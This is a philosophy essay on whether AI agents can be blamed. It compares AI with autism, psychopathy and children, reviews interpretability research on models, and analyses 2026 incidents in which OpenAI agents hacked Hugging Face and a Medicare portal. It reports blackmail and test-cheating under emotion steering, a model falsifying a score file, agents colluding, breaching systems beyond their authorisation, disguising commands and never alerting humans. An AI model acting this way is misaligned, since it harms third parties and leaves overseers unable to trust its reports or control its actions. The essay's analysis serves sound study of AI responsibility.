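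A person can have cognitive empathy (recognising what others feel) without affective empathy (sharing it), or the reverse. Autism seems mainly to affect the first, and psychopathy the second. An autistic woman may not notice that her friend is upset, but may be upset too once somebody tells her, whereas a psychopath may notice at once and not mind. If this is typical, autistic people have the feeling that psychopaths lack, so their conscientiousness doesn't show that morality is possible without that feeling.

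McGeer (2008), in *Varieties of moral agency*, accepts that people can be moral agents without much empathy but denies that reason alone moves them. Many autistic people have a strong need for order, and she thinks this passion makes moral rules matter to them. Other people may be moved more by compassion or by concern for their place in a group. On this view, a moral agent has to care about something, but not necessarily about other people's feelings. A robot that really cared about following fair rules might then qualify.

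Kenneth Richman and Raya Bidshahri consider what would follow if autism were a difficulty with theory of mind and responsibility depended on Strawson's reactive attitudes, though they endorse neither assumption. They conclude that autistic people would then have an excuse only in a limited range of situations. Suppose an autistic guest says that the curtains are ugly, without realising that his host made them and will be hurt. He would have an excuse for the remark but not for stealing her purse, because he doesn't need subtle insight into her mind to know that she wants to keep it.

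The same reasoning applies to Jarvis. A robot that was poor at reading people might have an excuse for insulting the neighbours, but much less of an excuse for knowingly poisoning their water. This counts against Kneer and Stuart's suggestion that theory of mind is the threshold for blame, at least as a claim about when blame is deserved.

Accounts that model blame on a conversation face a harder problem. *Conversation, Responsibility, and Autism Spectrum Disorder* raises the objection that, if responsibility requires following the unspoken meanings in a moral exchange, McKenna's version may leave out some autistic people who are plainly responsible. *Fine Cuts of Moral Agency* cites much evidence that many autistic people understand morality and that others rightly hold them accountable.

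### A deficit or a difference?

Autistic people differ a great deal in how well they read others. The best-known evidence for a deficit is a 1985 experiment by Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith, in which children watched a doll called Sally put a marble in a basket and leave. Another doll then moved the marble to a box. Sixteen of the twenty autistic children said that Sally would look in the box, which suggests that they didn't take her false belief into account. The other four answered correctly, as many autistic adults do, so it is false that autistic people in general lack theory of mind.

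According to *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020), a blog post by an autistic author, the philosopher Deborah Barnbaum nevertheless excludes autistic people from the moral community altogether. The author objects that the evidence for an empathy deficit is shaky and that prejudice has shaped how people interpret it.

Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, argues that non-autistic people also misread autistic people, and he calls this mutual misunderstanding the double empathy problem. In 2020, Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested a related idea by having people pass a story along a chain. All-autistic chains kept the details as well as all-non-autistic chains, while mixed chains lost more. A larger study in 2025, with 311 people, found no significant difference between the three kinds of chain. This weakens the evidence for a problem specific to mixed groups, but it also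 doesn't support the idea that autistic people communicate badly.

The dispute affects what we can conclude about blame from autism. If the difficulty lies partly in how autistic and non-autistic people understand each other, a low score on a test designed by non-autistic researchers doesn't show that someone lacks the capacity being tested. An autistic person may also reach the same understanding in other ways, such as by reasoning carefully or asking.

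### Children and partial blame

Young children acquire these capacities in stages. At three, many can tell that hitting is a different kind of wrong from talking in class, but most don't pass false-belief tests like the one with Sally until they are about four. They take years longer to learn to foresee complicated consequences and reliably control their impulses. A three-year-old can therefore pass a test that Blair's psychopathic prisoners failed, but people don't generally think the child is more responsible than the prisoners.

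People blame children more as these capacities develop. A parent may tell a three-year-old firmly that biting hurts, expect an apology from a seven-year-old and resent the same behaviour in a teenager. Strawson thought that parents shift gradually from managing a child to holding the child responsible. The common law traditionally presumed that children under seven could not commit crimes, and presumed the same of children between seven and fourteen unless the prosecution showed that the child knew the act was wrong.

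Research on adolescents complicates the findings on psychopathy. *Do Juvenile Offenders Have Different Morals?*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reports that young offenders with psychopathic traits had a broader range of abnormalities in moral reasoning than researchers have found in adults. The difference may arise because their reasoning matures with age, or because they learn which answers people want to hear.

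Parents also have a reason to blame a child, since treating her as slightly more responsible than she is can help her become more responsible. This reason would apply to the robot Jarvis only if it could learn from what people said to it. If it couldn't, the neighbours would gain nothing by blaming it rather than complaining to the engineers.

### Psychopaths and AI agents

Journalists sometimes call AI systems psychopaths. Nerantzi (2025), in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, finds that AI systems and psychopaths both lack moral emotions, such as guilt and compassion, and the empathy that goes with them, but that both have instrumental rationality, the ability to choose effective means to an end. Both can also imitate concern, as when a customer service chatbot detects anger in a message and sends a soothing reply.

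Nerantzi compares only certain kinds of AI and psychopath. The AI is an agent built to choose whatever actions best achieve its goal. The psychopath is "subclinical", meaning callous and manipulative but not especially impulsive, and may be successful in finance. She likens both to *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational and selfish person of economic theory.

The restriction makes the comparison more accurate but limits the evidence for it. Blair and Aharoni studied prisoners, and Levy excludes successful planners from his argument about persons. Nerantzi also writes that psychopaths treat every wrong as conventional, but the men in Blair's 1995 study tended to insist that conventional wrongs were wrong whatever anyone said. Psychopaths' explanations support her claim better. When Blair and colleagues asked why it was wrong to hit a child, some psychopaths said only that it wasn't socially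 acceptable.

She concedes that AI agents differ from psychopaths in several ways. AI agents are human creations, and there isn't enough evidence to say that they are conscious or can feel pleasure and pain. They also can't choose or reassess their goals. Both lack moral emotions, but for different reasons. Psychopaths could in principle have these emotions, whereas she thinks AI agents can't have them unless they can feel.

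A psychopath also differs from an AI agent in looking after himself. Nerantzi describes both as calculating their own interest, but an AI agent may only be pursuing a goal somebody assigned to it. When Jarvis puts the harvest ahead of the neighbours' health, Shill & Co. makes the money. A closer human comparison might be an employee who follows the company's targets without caring who gets hurt, although the employee, unlike the AI agent, could resign.

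Nerantzi then compares the arguments about whether psychopaths and AI agents are responsible. The Denial Thesis, as she calls it, holds that an agent needs moral emotions to respond to moral reasons, so neither is morally responsible and neither should be criminally responsible. The Acceptance Thesis allows criminal responsibility without those emotions. Its supporters usually hold psychopaths morally responsible too, because psychopaths can reason about what to do. But for AI, some would separate criminal responsibility from moral responsibility, as the law arguably does with companies.

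Most writers deny that AI agents are responsible, and many give the lack of moral emotions as one reason. Nerantzi argues that, to be consistent, those who do should reconsider whether courts are right to hold psychopaths criminally responsible, and perhaps support widening the insanity defence to cover emotional impairments. Conversely, she argues, anyone who thinks the law treats psychopaths correctly can't exclude AI agents merely because they lack moral emotions. This removes one objection to holding AI agents criminally responsible but, as she says, doesn't show that they are responsible.

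She argues that the choice between the two theses shows what people think criminal law is for, and she does not make that choice herself. Supporters of the Denial Thesis want a conviction to be a true statement about the offender's mind. Supporters of the Acceptance Thesis, she says, look to behaviour and social recognition, and see criminal law as a way of securing cooperation.

This contrast is too simple, because Scanlon and Talbert hold psychopaths responsible for what their acts reveal about their attitudes, and attitudes are as much a part of the mind as emotions are. Someone who agrees with them can consistently blame a psychopath for his contempt but refuse to blame Jarvis, which may be indifferent only in the sense that it has no attitudes at all.

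### What carries over to machines

A single human case can disprove a claim about all responsible agents. If some people who read others poorly are still blameworthy, then neither a person nor a robot has to read others well to be blameworthy. But in these cases the capacities are usually weak rather than absent. An autistic man who misses a hint still knows that other people have beliefs, and a psychopath who scores 35 on Hare's checklist may feel some guilt. Such cases therefore don't show that an agent with no theory of mind or no emotion at all could deserve blame.

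These cases also don't show that the capacities a person still has would be enough in a machine to make it responsible. A psychopath who feels little for others can still be hurt, enjoy a meal and lose his temper. People who think he deserves blame may be relying on these other capacities without noticing. A robot with the same scores for reasoning and theory of mind might have none of these other capacities.

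Levy's objection to the forced-choice test applies more easily to machines. A person can learn which acts others call wrong without treating the harm those acts do as a reason to avoid them. A machine that learned the word "wrong" from people's writing could do the same.

No human case leaves out only consciousness and keeps every other capacity. Sleepwalkers may come closest, since some can unlock doors or drive cars while apparently unaware of what they are doing. Courts have acquitted sleepwalkers of serious crimes. But sleepwalkers also can't weigh reasons, remember their plans or answer questions sensibly, so we can't tell from their cases whether they have an excuse because they felt nothing or because they had lost control.

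## Tests of current AI systems for the same capacities

Kneer and Stuart could stipulate what Jarvis was able to do, but researchers studying a real system have to find out, either from its behavior or from the numbers inside it. Most of the systems they now test are large language models, programs that learn to predict text by training on a vast amount of human writing. Developers then train them further to act as assistants. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models.

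### Reading and changing a model's activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, the list has 4,096 numbers. Researchers treat the list as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions and look for directions that correspond to concepts.

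Their simplest tool is the linear probe. Suppose they want to know whether a model registers that a character in a story acted deliberately. They run many stories through the model, record the activation z for each one, and look for weights w and a constant b that make

probability that the act was deliberate = σ(w·z + b)

come out near 1 for deliberate acts and near 0 for the rest. Here w·z means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. They then try the probe on stories it hasn't seen. If the two kinds of story count equally, guessing would be right 50% of the time.

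A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers add a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model is running, which they call steering, and see whether its answer changes. Any large enough change to the activations can disturb a model, so a careful experiment also tests a vector of the same size in a random direction.

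### How models represent blame

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) used both methods to study how models judge responsibility and blame. In one story, a general orders an artillery strike on either of two abandoned buildings, unaware that workers are cleaning one of them. His platoon leader knows about the workers but chooses that building anyway, and the workers are injured. The model has to say whether the general, the platoon leader and a soldier who also knew each deserve no, low, medium or high blame. Two psychologists labelled the answers independently, and the researchers kept the 7,639 questions on which the psychologists agreed.

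The best of 32 models, Grok-4.3, gave the psychologists' exact answer 58% of the time. That is well above chance, but chance is a low standard. A much simpler text classifier that the researchers trained on the task scored 43% for responsibility and 32% for blame, about the same as some of the smaller language models. The scores also measure agreement with only two psychologists, whose judgments may not match those of people in general.

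Yu and colleagues then probed five small models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families for five factors that psychologists think shape blame: whether the agent acted intentionally, acted freely, foresaw the outcome, could have prevented it and had a duty to prevent it. The probes detected intention and duty most accurately, at close to 90% in the three larger models. Shifting activations along the probe directions for these two factors also changed all five models' judgements of both responsibility and blame as psychologists would predict. A shift counted as effective only if it moved clearly more than half of the judgements in the predicted direction, compared with no shift, a random shift and a shift from a probe trained on scrambled labels.

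Foreknowledge had a weaker effect. Steering the Qwen models along the foreknowledge direction reliably changed their judgements of responsibility but not of blame. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, however, what Jarvis knew mattered more to human readers than anything else. Part of the reason may be that Yu and colleagues counted an agent as having foreknowledge if it either knew or should have known what would happen. This groups the farmhand who read the warning on the sack with the one who never looked at it, so their study can't show whether these models distinguish recklessness from negligence.

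It also tested the models as judges of other people. A model that represents what the platoon leader knew can do some of a juror's job but might not represent its own acts the same way.

### Harm and other moral concepts

A model could recognise that something is morally bad without distinguishing one kind of wrong from another. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) tested for this by training separate probes for six kinds of moral concern: harm, cheating, oppression, betrayal, defiance of authority and degradation. Each probe finds a direction in the model's internal representations, and the six directions would be nearly the same if the models only detected badness in general. The average cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.26. So the models represented the six kinds of wrong as different but related. The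 arrangement seems to reflect how the concepts occur together in the training text.

A model would need separate directions for harm and for defying authority to tell moral wrongs from conventional ones, as three-year-olds can, but having them doesn't show that it draws the distinction. Tests of this on language models are hard to find. Giving a model Blair's questions would prove little, because psychologists have published them with the expected answers and the model may have read both. A better test would be to give the model invented rules and observe what it does. A model that draws the distinction should stop following a harmless rule if someone in charge waives it, but still refuse to hurt anyone if the same person allows it.

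Other tests examine whether models apply moral concepts consistently. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, describes experiments in which models changed their moral justifications to suit the politics of the person asking, and scored lower on a test of moral reasoning when researchers changed the wording or the language. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites 2024 work that found gaps between the principles models endorsed and their verdicts on particular cases.

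Newer models sound more consistent, but some still show a gap between their moral reasoning and their choices. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) scored 13 models on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to acting on universal principles. Nearly all the answers used the language of the top two stages, regardless of model size or dilemma. Most human adults reason at the middle stages. In some of the models, the justification didn't fit the chosen action. The paper calls this "moral ventriloquism" and suggests that training teaches models how mature moral reasoning sounds. It acknowledges that this explanation is only inferred from correlations, but the mismatch alone is a reason not to treat a model's moral vocabulary as evidence of what drives its choices.

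None of this counts against the models having concepts of harm, which are all that recklessness requires. A hypocrite has the concept too.

### Acting on somebody else's false belief

The early dispute about theory of mind in language models was about tests based on stories. In a typical story, a woman finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn, and the model has to say what she believes is inside. Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that models could pass such tests. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new stories for the version Kosinski published in 2024, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do.

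Tomer Ullman replied by changing small details of the story. When the bag was transparent, so that the woman could see the popcorn, the older GPT-3.5 often still answered as if she had been fooled. This looks like pattern matching, though a model trained only on text may have known too little about transparent bags rather than about minds. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 did at least as well as people on a range of tests, including false-belief stories. However, the standard stories and their answers are widely available online, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that one success is therefore weak evidence of theory of mind.

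One way around this is to make the model use another person's belief instead of describing it. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) did this with GPT-4, by then an old model, and found that it often chose an action without taking the belief into account. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tested 28 models released since May 2024 in a game between two teams of two. In one round, the model's teammate, B, puts an apple in a bag and leaves the room. An opponent moves the apple to a box and puts a ball in the bag. The model sees all this and learns that the referee is about to ask B what is in the bag. A correct answer earns the team a point. The model can tell B something first, for a half-point penalty, or pass without penalty.

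The right move depends entirely on what B believes.

| B's belief about the bag | Team's score if the model passes | Team's score if it tells B |
|---|---|---|
| It holds the apple (false) | 0 | 0.5 |
| It holds the ball (true) | 1 | 0.5 |

B left before the switch, so the model should tell B about it. If B had watched the switch, telling B would waste half a point. If the referee were about to ask an opponent, the model should keep quiet or lie.

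When models could not write out their reasoning before moving, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any of the tasks, while the newest matched the ten human players at tracking what others knew. The best models were almost perfect when they could write out their reasoning first.

Ackerman also asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, direct questions about the same scenes, again without letting them reason first. They identified the teammate's false belief correctly 99.7% of the time. In the version of the game where the teammate's belief was sometimes true and sometimes false, a comparable group of models made the right move only 64.3% of the time. Many of these errors may come from telling the teammate the answer when he doesn't need it, rather than from misjudging what he believes. Ackerman found that models tend to tell him the answer when they can't reason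 first, and a model that always did so would be right whenever he was mistaken, wrong whenever he wasn't, and score 50%. The gap therefore doesn't establish that models can describe beliefs but can't use them. In a similar task, about whether the teammate knew what was in the container, the gap was much smaller, with 95.0% correct on direct questions and 89.3% in the game.

The models did badly at recognising their own ignorance. When the player had left the room while others stayed behind, the contents of the container might have changed, so the player should have asked. Without written reasoning, the models chose correctly 53.2% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and direct questions raised this only to 61.5%. Some recent models reached human level when they could reason first. Recognising one's own ignorance may matter as much for blame as understanding other people's minds. A robot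 that doesn't notice that its soil survey is three years old will underestimate the danger to the wells, and its ignorance would partly excuse it.

Models scored lower when they had to track more changes in what the players believed, while adding irrelevant events had little consistent effect on models that answered at once, as if they were keeping track of beliefs in particular. This counts against the objection, which a sceptic can still raise, that the written reasoning only triggers patterns the model has memorised. The game covers only knowledge, belief and whose side people are on, not what they want or feel. Skill at it doesn't imply concern for others either. Models that reasoned first were also more willing to lie to their opponents, which the rules allow, and better at choosing when to do it.

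### Emotion vectors

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, looked for representations of emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. Each story was about a character who feels that emotion, and it could not use the word or a close synonym. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. The result was a direction for that emotion, which they call an emotion vector. They also removed patterns that appeared in emotionally neutral text.

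The vectors respond to meaning rather than to emotional words. When a user wrote about taking Tylenol for back pain, raising only the number of milligrams from a safe dose to a dangerous one changed how active different emotion vectors were. In a long programming session, the "desperate" vector became active when the model registered how many tokens it had used with work still to do. This resembles the emotional Jarvis's distress at a low battery, but it is a single example that the researchers selected.

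Steering with the vectors changed the model's behaviour. In one test, the model plays an email assistant that learns it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In another, it has to write code that sums a list of numbers faster than any legitimate solution could, but it can cheat by exploiting a regularity in the test data. The table shows how often the model resorted to blackmail or cheating. Each steering adjustment was 5% of the typical size of an activation.

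| | No steering | More "desperate" | Less "desperate" | More "calm" | Less "calm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 22% | 72% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Cheating | 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

General damage to the model is unlikely to explain these very large effects, because steering it equally strongly in opposite directions had opposite results. The vectors also changed the model's stated preferences. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed text about an activity raised that activity's Elo rating by 212 points. If the scale works as it does in chess, an activity previously rated equal to another would now be preferred to it about 77% of the time.

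The blackmail figures come from one scenario and an early version of the model. The finished version wasn't used because it recognised the scenario as a test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone. Other groups have found similar directions in other models, with less dramatic results. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) studied nine models from five families, and steering changed behaviour even in a tiny one with 124 million parameters. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three people who didn't know which texts had been steered agreed that the tone had shifted as intended between joy and anger. But the angry texts were mostly garbled swearing, so steering can also make a model's output incoherent.

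It is harder to tell whether an emotion vector is anything like an emotion. To write a desperate character, a novelist needs to understand desperation but not to feel it. Sofroniew and colleagues use a similar comparison, describing the assistant as a character that the model is writing. They found that the model uses the same vectors to represent the emotions of the assistant, the user and people in stories. The vectors also track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whereas a person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The researchers did not find a lasting emotional state belonging to the assistant, but they don't rule one out.

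The researchers call what they found "functional emotions" and say that it does not imply that the model feels anything. The comparison with a novelist is less reassuring than it sounds for a model that acts as an assistant, because the assistant can send emails, which a novelist's desperate character can't do.

Some of the 171 words, such as "guilty" and "remorseful", name the emotions that matter most to theories of blame. A vector for "guilty" shows that the model represents guilt. To show anything like remorse, researchers would also have to find that the vector activates when the model itself has caused harm and that it changes what the model does next.

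### What a model can report and reason with

Access consciousness is easier to test than feeling, because it is defined by what a system can do with information. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) looked for it in several Claude models. The paper starts from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that the brain does most of its work in separate processes outside awareness, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that many of these processes can read.

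Their tool is the Jacobian lens. At a given layer, they calculate how a tiny change in an activation would change the model's final activations, both at that point in the text and later on. They average the answer over a thousand prompts to get a matrix J. To read an activation h, they multiply it by J, rescale the result, and then apply the matrix that the model itself uses to turn final activations into scores for words:

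word scores = W × norm(J × h)

The highest-scoring words are those that the activation generally makes the model more likely to say at some point, even if not immediately. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of the model's activity that a few of these word directions can capture.

The researchers then edited the model's internal activity. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, the lens showed "soccer" just before the answer. Replacing the soccer direction with the rugby one made the model say "rugby". This is partly expected, because the method looks for activity that influences words. The results on reasoning are more surprising. When the model was given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. After the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the model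 answered 6 instead of 8. Across fifty questions that needed an unspoken intermediate step, such swaps changed the answer as intended 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

A single edit replacing "France" with "China" also changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. This is relevant to concepts too, because Evans's test is whether a thinker can combine the same idea with many others. But across sixteen kinds of question, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and worst for number words. The risk that Jarvis ignored is a number, 20%, so this method might fail to detect it even in a model that was using it.

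Models do some things without using the J-space. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space of a model reading a Spanish passage, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in the language, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, removing the J-space's most active contents left the model fluent but nearly eliminated its multi-step reasoning.

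Some information in these models is therefore available for both reasoning and report, which is most of what access consciousness means. The researchers list several differences between the model and a brain. For instance, information passes through the model's layers in one direction, while a brain's workspace sends signals back and forth. The lens also recognises only concepts that match a single token. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, comment on the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Some of the findings were responses to questions they asked one of the researchers during the work. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on felt experience. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the findings don't show whether Claude has experiences.

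The examples most relevant to recklessness involve misconduct. In a test before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, Anthropic asked the model to improve a system's performance score. It edited the score file instead, and the lens showed "manipulation" as it typed the false figures. This is some evidence that the model represented its action in morally relevant terms while acting, though a single word is limited evidence of a state of mind.

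The lens also revealed a problem with staged tests. As Sonnet 4.5 read the emails in the blackmail scenario, its J-space contained "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model never blackmailed anyone before the researchers suppressed the words connected with being tested, but sometimes did afterwards. Good behaviour in such a test may therefore be weak evidence of what the model would do to a real person. Bad behaviour is ambiguous too, because an agent that believes its victim is fictional isn't knowingly putting anyone at risk.

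### Which Jarvis does a current model resemble?

A language model is no longer a natural starting point for building the simple Jarvis, which has the concept POTATO but not POLLUTION, because a model trained on a large part of the internet also acquires concepts of pollution and health. A narrow controller that only adjusts a sprayer could still match the simple Jarvis. The table compares the best current language models with the capacities that Kneer and Stuart added.

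| Added capacity | Do current models have it? | Main evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLLUTION, HUMAN HEALTH | Very probably | They represent harm separately from other wrongs, and can use one concept in several tasks | Nobody in these studies tested these two concepts |
| Language | Yes | They hold long conversations and give relevant replies | Their stated reasons may not be what moved them |
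| Theory of mind | Largely, for knowledge and belief | The best are almost perfect in Ackerman's game if they can reason first | Little evidence here about desires and feelings |
| Learned analogues of emotion | Partly | Emotion vectors change what Claude Sonnet 4.5 does | They may be concepts of emotion rather than emotional states |

A current model therefore comes close to the social Jarvis. On theory of mind, Kneer and Stuart's robot does slightly more than Ackerman tested, because it checks its guesses about people against what it observes, whereas the game gave the models only one move per scene. The cheating experiment raises a doubt about language, because models steered towards desperation cheated more but often wrote nothing that sounded desperate, so their explanations left out one of the causes.

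The emotional Jarvis is a poorer match for language models. It uses its own internal states to understand people, whereas language models seem to have first learned about human emotions from text and then used the same representations when acting as assistants. The models go further than the robot in one respect, because these representations can affect how they treat people. Kneer and Stuart don't say in their story that the robot's distress affects how it treats anyone.

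This composite also comes from several models. The evidence about emotion and most of the evidence about access come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the theory of mind scores come from a wider group, and the probes for blame come from models small enough to run on a good laptop. The tests show what models can do when a task calls for it. Models may not use the same capacities otherwise, just as a person who understands pollution may not think of it while spreading fertilizer.

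Researchers could test whether a model could be in Jarvis's position by putting it in charge of a simulated farm and leaving the 20% figure in a safety document. They could use the lens to check whether anything like "poison" or "illness" appeared as the model decided what to spread, then replace that concept with a harmless one and see whether the decision changed. If the model spread the fertilizer with or without the swap, they would also have to check its J-space for "fictional".

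## Incidents in which AI agents caused harm

In two incidents in 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, entered real computer systems that they had no permission to use.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release could hack. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages. About 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

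OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the AI evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, study about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and wrote. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. These agents had worked out how to produce the flag by cheating, but believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. Most attacked Hugging Face to try to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flag days earlier and passed without the attack.

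### What the agents wrote about permission

These models write out their reasoning in a chain of thought as they work. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that their actions were not part of their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. In late July, about a month before these findings were published, Fortune (2026) had written that the AI "didn't know it was hacking".

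Fortune also quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That may well be true, but a man who breaks into an office only to read a file still knows that he has no right to be there.

Some agents seem to have treated one another's messages as permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused after writing that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. A human employee who acted on a go-ahead from a colleague with no authority to give it would have a poor excuse. The agent's excuse may be slightly better, because OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents in some settings.

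A few agents refused to take part, and one of them called the attack clearly unethical. But of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that alerted one.

### Did the agents meet the knowledge condition?

The table takes the four things of which John, who started the treadmill, might have to be aware, and applies them to the agents.

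| The agent must be aware of | What the record shows | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| What it is doing | Agents wrote that they were attacking a third party with a leaked credential | These words expressed a belief that guided the agent |
| The moral significance | Some agents called the attack unethical or asked whether it was | They saw this as a reason to stop |
| The likely consequences | One agent avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the risk | Agents thought about the people who would be affected |
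| An alternative | Some agents declined | The others could have declined too |

The evidence is strongest for the first item and weakest for consequences, since the quoted passages are much more about permission than about who might be hurt. The weaker evidence on consequences matters less here than it would for Jarvis. Poisoning someone is wrong because of what it does to them, but breaking into a company's systems is wrong largely because the company hasn't agreed to it. The agents wrote repeatedly about that lack of agreement.

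OpenAI later found that the agents could become over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran them with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT. Their behaviour therefore responds to how they are set up, but this is weaker than responding to moral reasons. The test also changed the instructions and the software together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

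The rows also draw on different agents. Each agent was a separate run of a model, so what one agent knew isn't grounds for holding another responsible. Wijk and colleagues searched only 10 to 30 transcripts to find out whether agents understood that they were doing something unintended, and they don't say what proportion of the agents did. The record supports the claim that some agents knew the attack was unauthorised, but not that any particular one of the 700 did.

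### The four capacities in the record

The agents used the relevant concepts in situations that nobody had prepared for them. One agent had found a way to send email and considered asking the owner of a private dataset for access. It asked the other agents to consent or veto. An agent called 38148c vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating people into giving access), and the first agent dropped it. Wijk and colleagues credit 38148c with finding the leaked credentials that agents used against Hugging Face. Objecting to a polite email during a break-in is odd, but people also apply their moral concepts unevenly. That the agents had these concepts is a fairly safe inference.

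The evidence for theory of mind is more limited. One agent chose between stolen accounts by asking which would look more established and so be more likely to have a request approved. Others gave malicious files harmless-sounding descriptions. These choices make sense if the agents were predicting what someone who saw the request or file would think. However, the agents spent most of their effort predicting what an automated scorer would do, and those predictions were wrong.

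The agents could clearly use language, since they negotiated, complained and even apologised to one another for false alarms. But nobody asked them to answer for the attack. OpenAI had shut down the research model and restricted access to it, so Wijk and colleagues couldn't question it. A new run of the model would remember nothing of the attack anyway, and could only comment on the transcript as an outsider might.

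The only recorded evidence of emotion-like states is what the agents wrote. They wrote "OH MY GOD!" when they discovered the message board, and one did what it called an "emotional check" before apparently deciding to give up its remaining budget to help the others. No one has reported looking for emotion vectors in these runs, so it is unclear whether any internal state functioned as excitement or reluctance.

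The agents were also loyal to one another. Several ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing the test, because the results would help their peers. The confidence trickster who is devoted to his daughter can care about people but doesn't care about his victims, and one might say the same of these agents. But their training in cooperation could produce this behaviour without any concern for anyone, and Wijk and colleagues' evidence can't show which explanation is right.

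### Why written reasoning is imperfect evidence

Much of this evidence consists of what the agents wrote to themselves. A chain of thought can leave out what caused the model's behavior, as in the experiment where steering Claude towards desperation made it cheat without writing anything that sounded desperate. Similarly, an agent that never mentioned permission may still have represented internally that it had none. A chain of thought can also contain sentences that don't affect what the model does. Human writing includes many examples of people remarking that something is unethical before doing it anyway, and a model trained on that writing could produce the remark for that reason alone.

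The agents in this case also had a motive to falsify their records. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent made it look as if it had run a different command from the real one, though all the examples Wijk and colleagues found were small tests. Surprisingly, the agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, and one wondered whether anybody logged its reasoning. This makes the reasoning more credible than if they had expected the scorer to read it.

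The public also sees the evidence only after it has been selected, paraphrased and summarised. OpenAI let the researchers quote only thirty passages of raw reasoning, so they paraphrased many others, including some whose meaning they weren't sure about. The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did most of the analysis. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious changes under an innocent description, but the model that summarised the episode didn't make the deception clear. A second model, asked to check the summary, suggested that the first might have overstated the episode's seriousness, because the other agents had approved the changes.

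The agents' actions provide evidence of what they knew that doesn't depend on their chain of thought. They were instructed to use only the intended weakness, and they went to great lengths to hide that they had broken this rule. This is hard to explain unless they had registered the rule. It is better evidence that they knew they were cheating on the test than that they knew they were wronging Hugging Face.

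### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent opened non-public statistics on a website of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI says the agent was looking for answers during an evaluation and reached no personal health records. Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak*, a Turkish report based on a Guardian article, adds that the agent met a digital barrier and tried to get past it although nobody had told it to.

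These accounts include none of the agent's reasoning, so they don't show whether it met the knowledge condition. An agent that tries to get around a barrier may know that the barrier is meant to keep it out, or it may treat the barrier as a technical fault, like a broken link.

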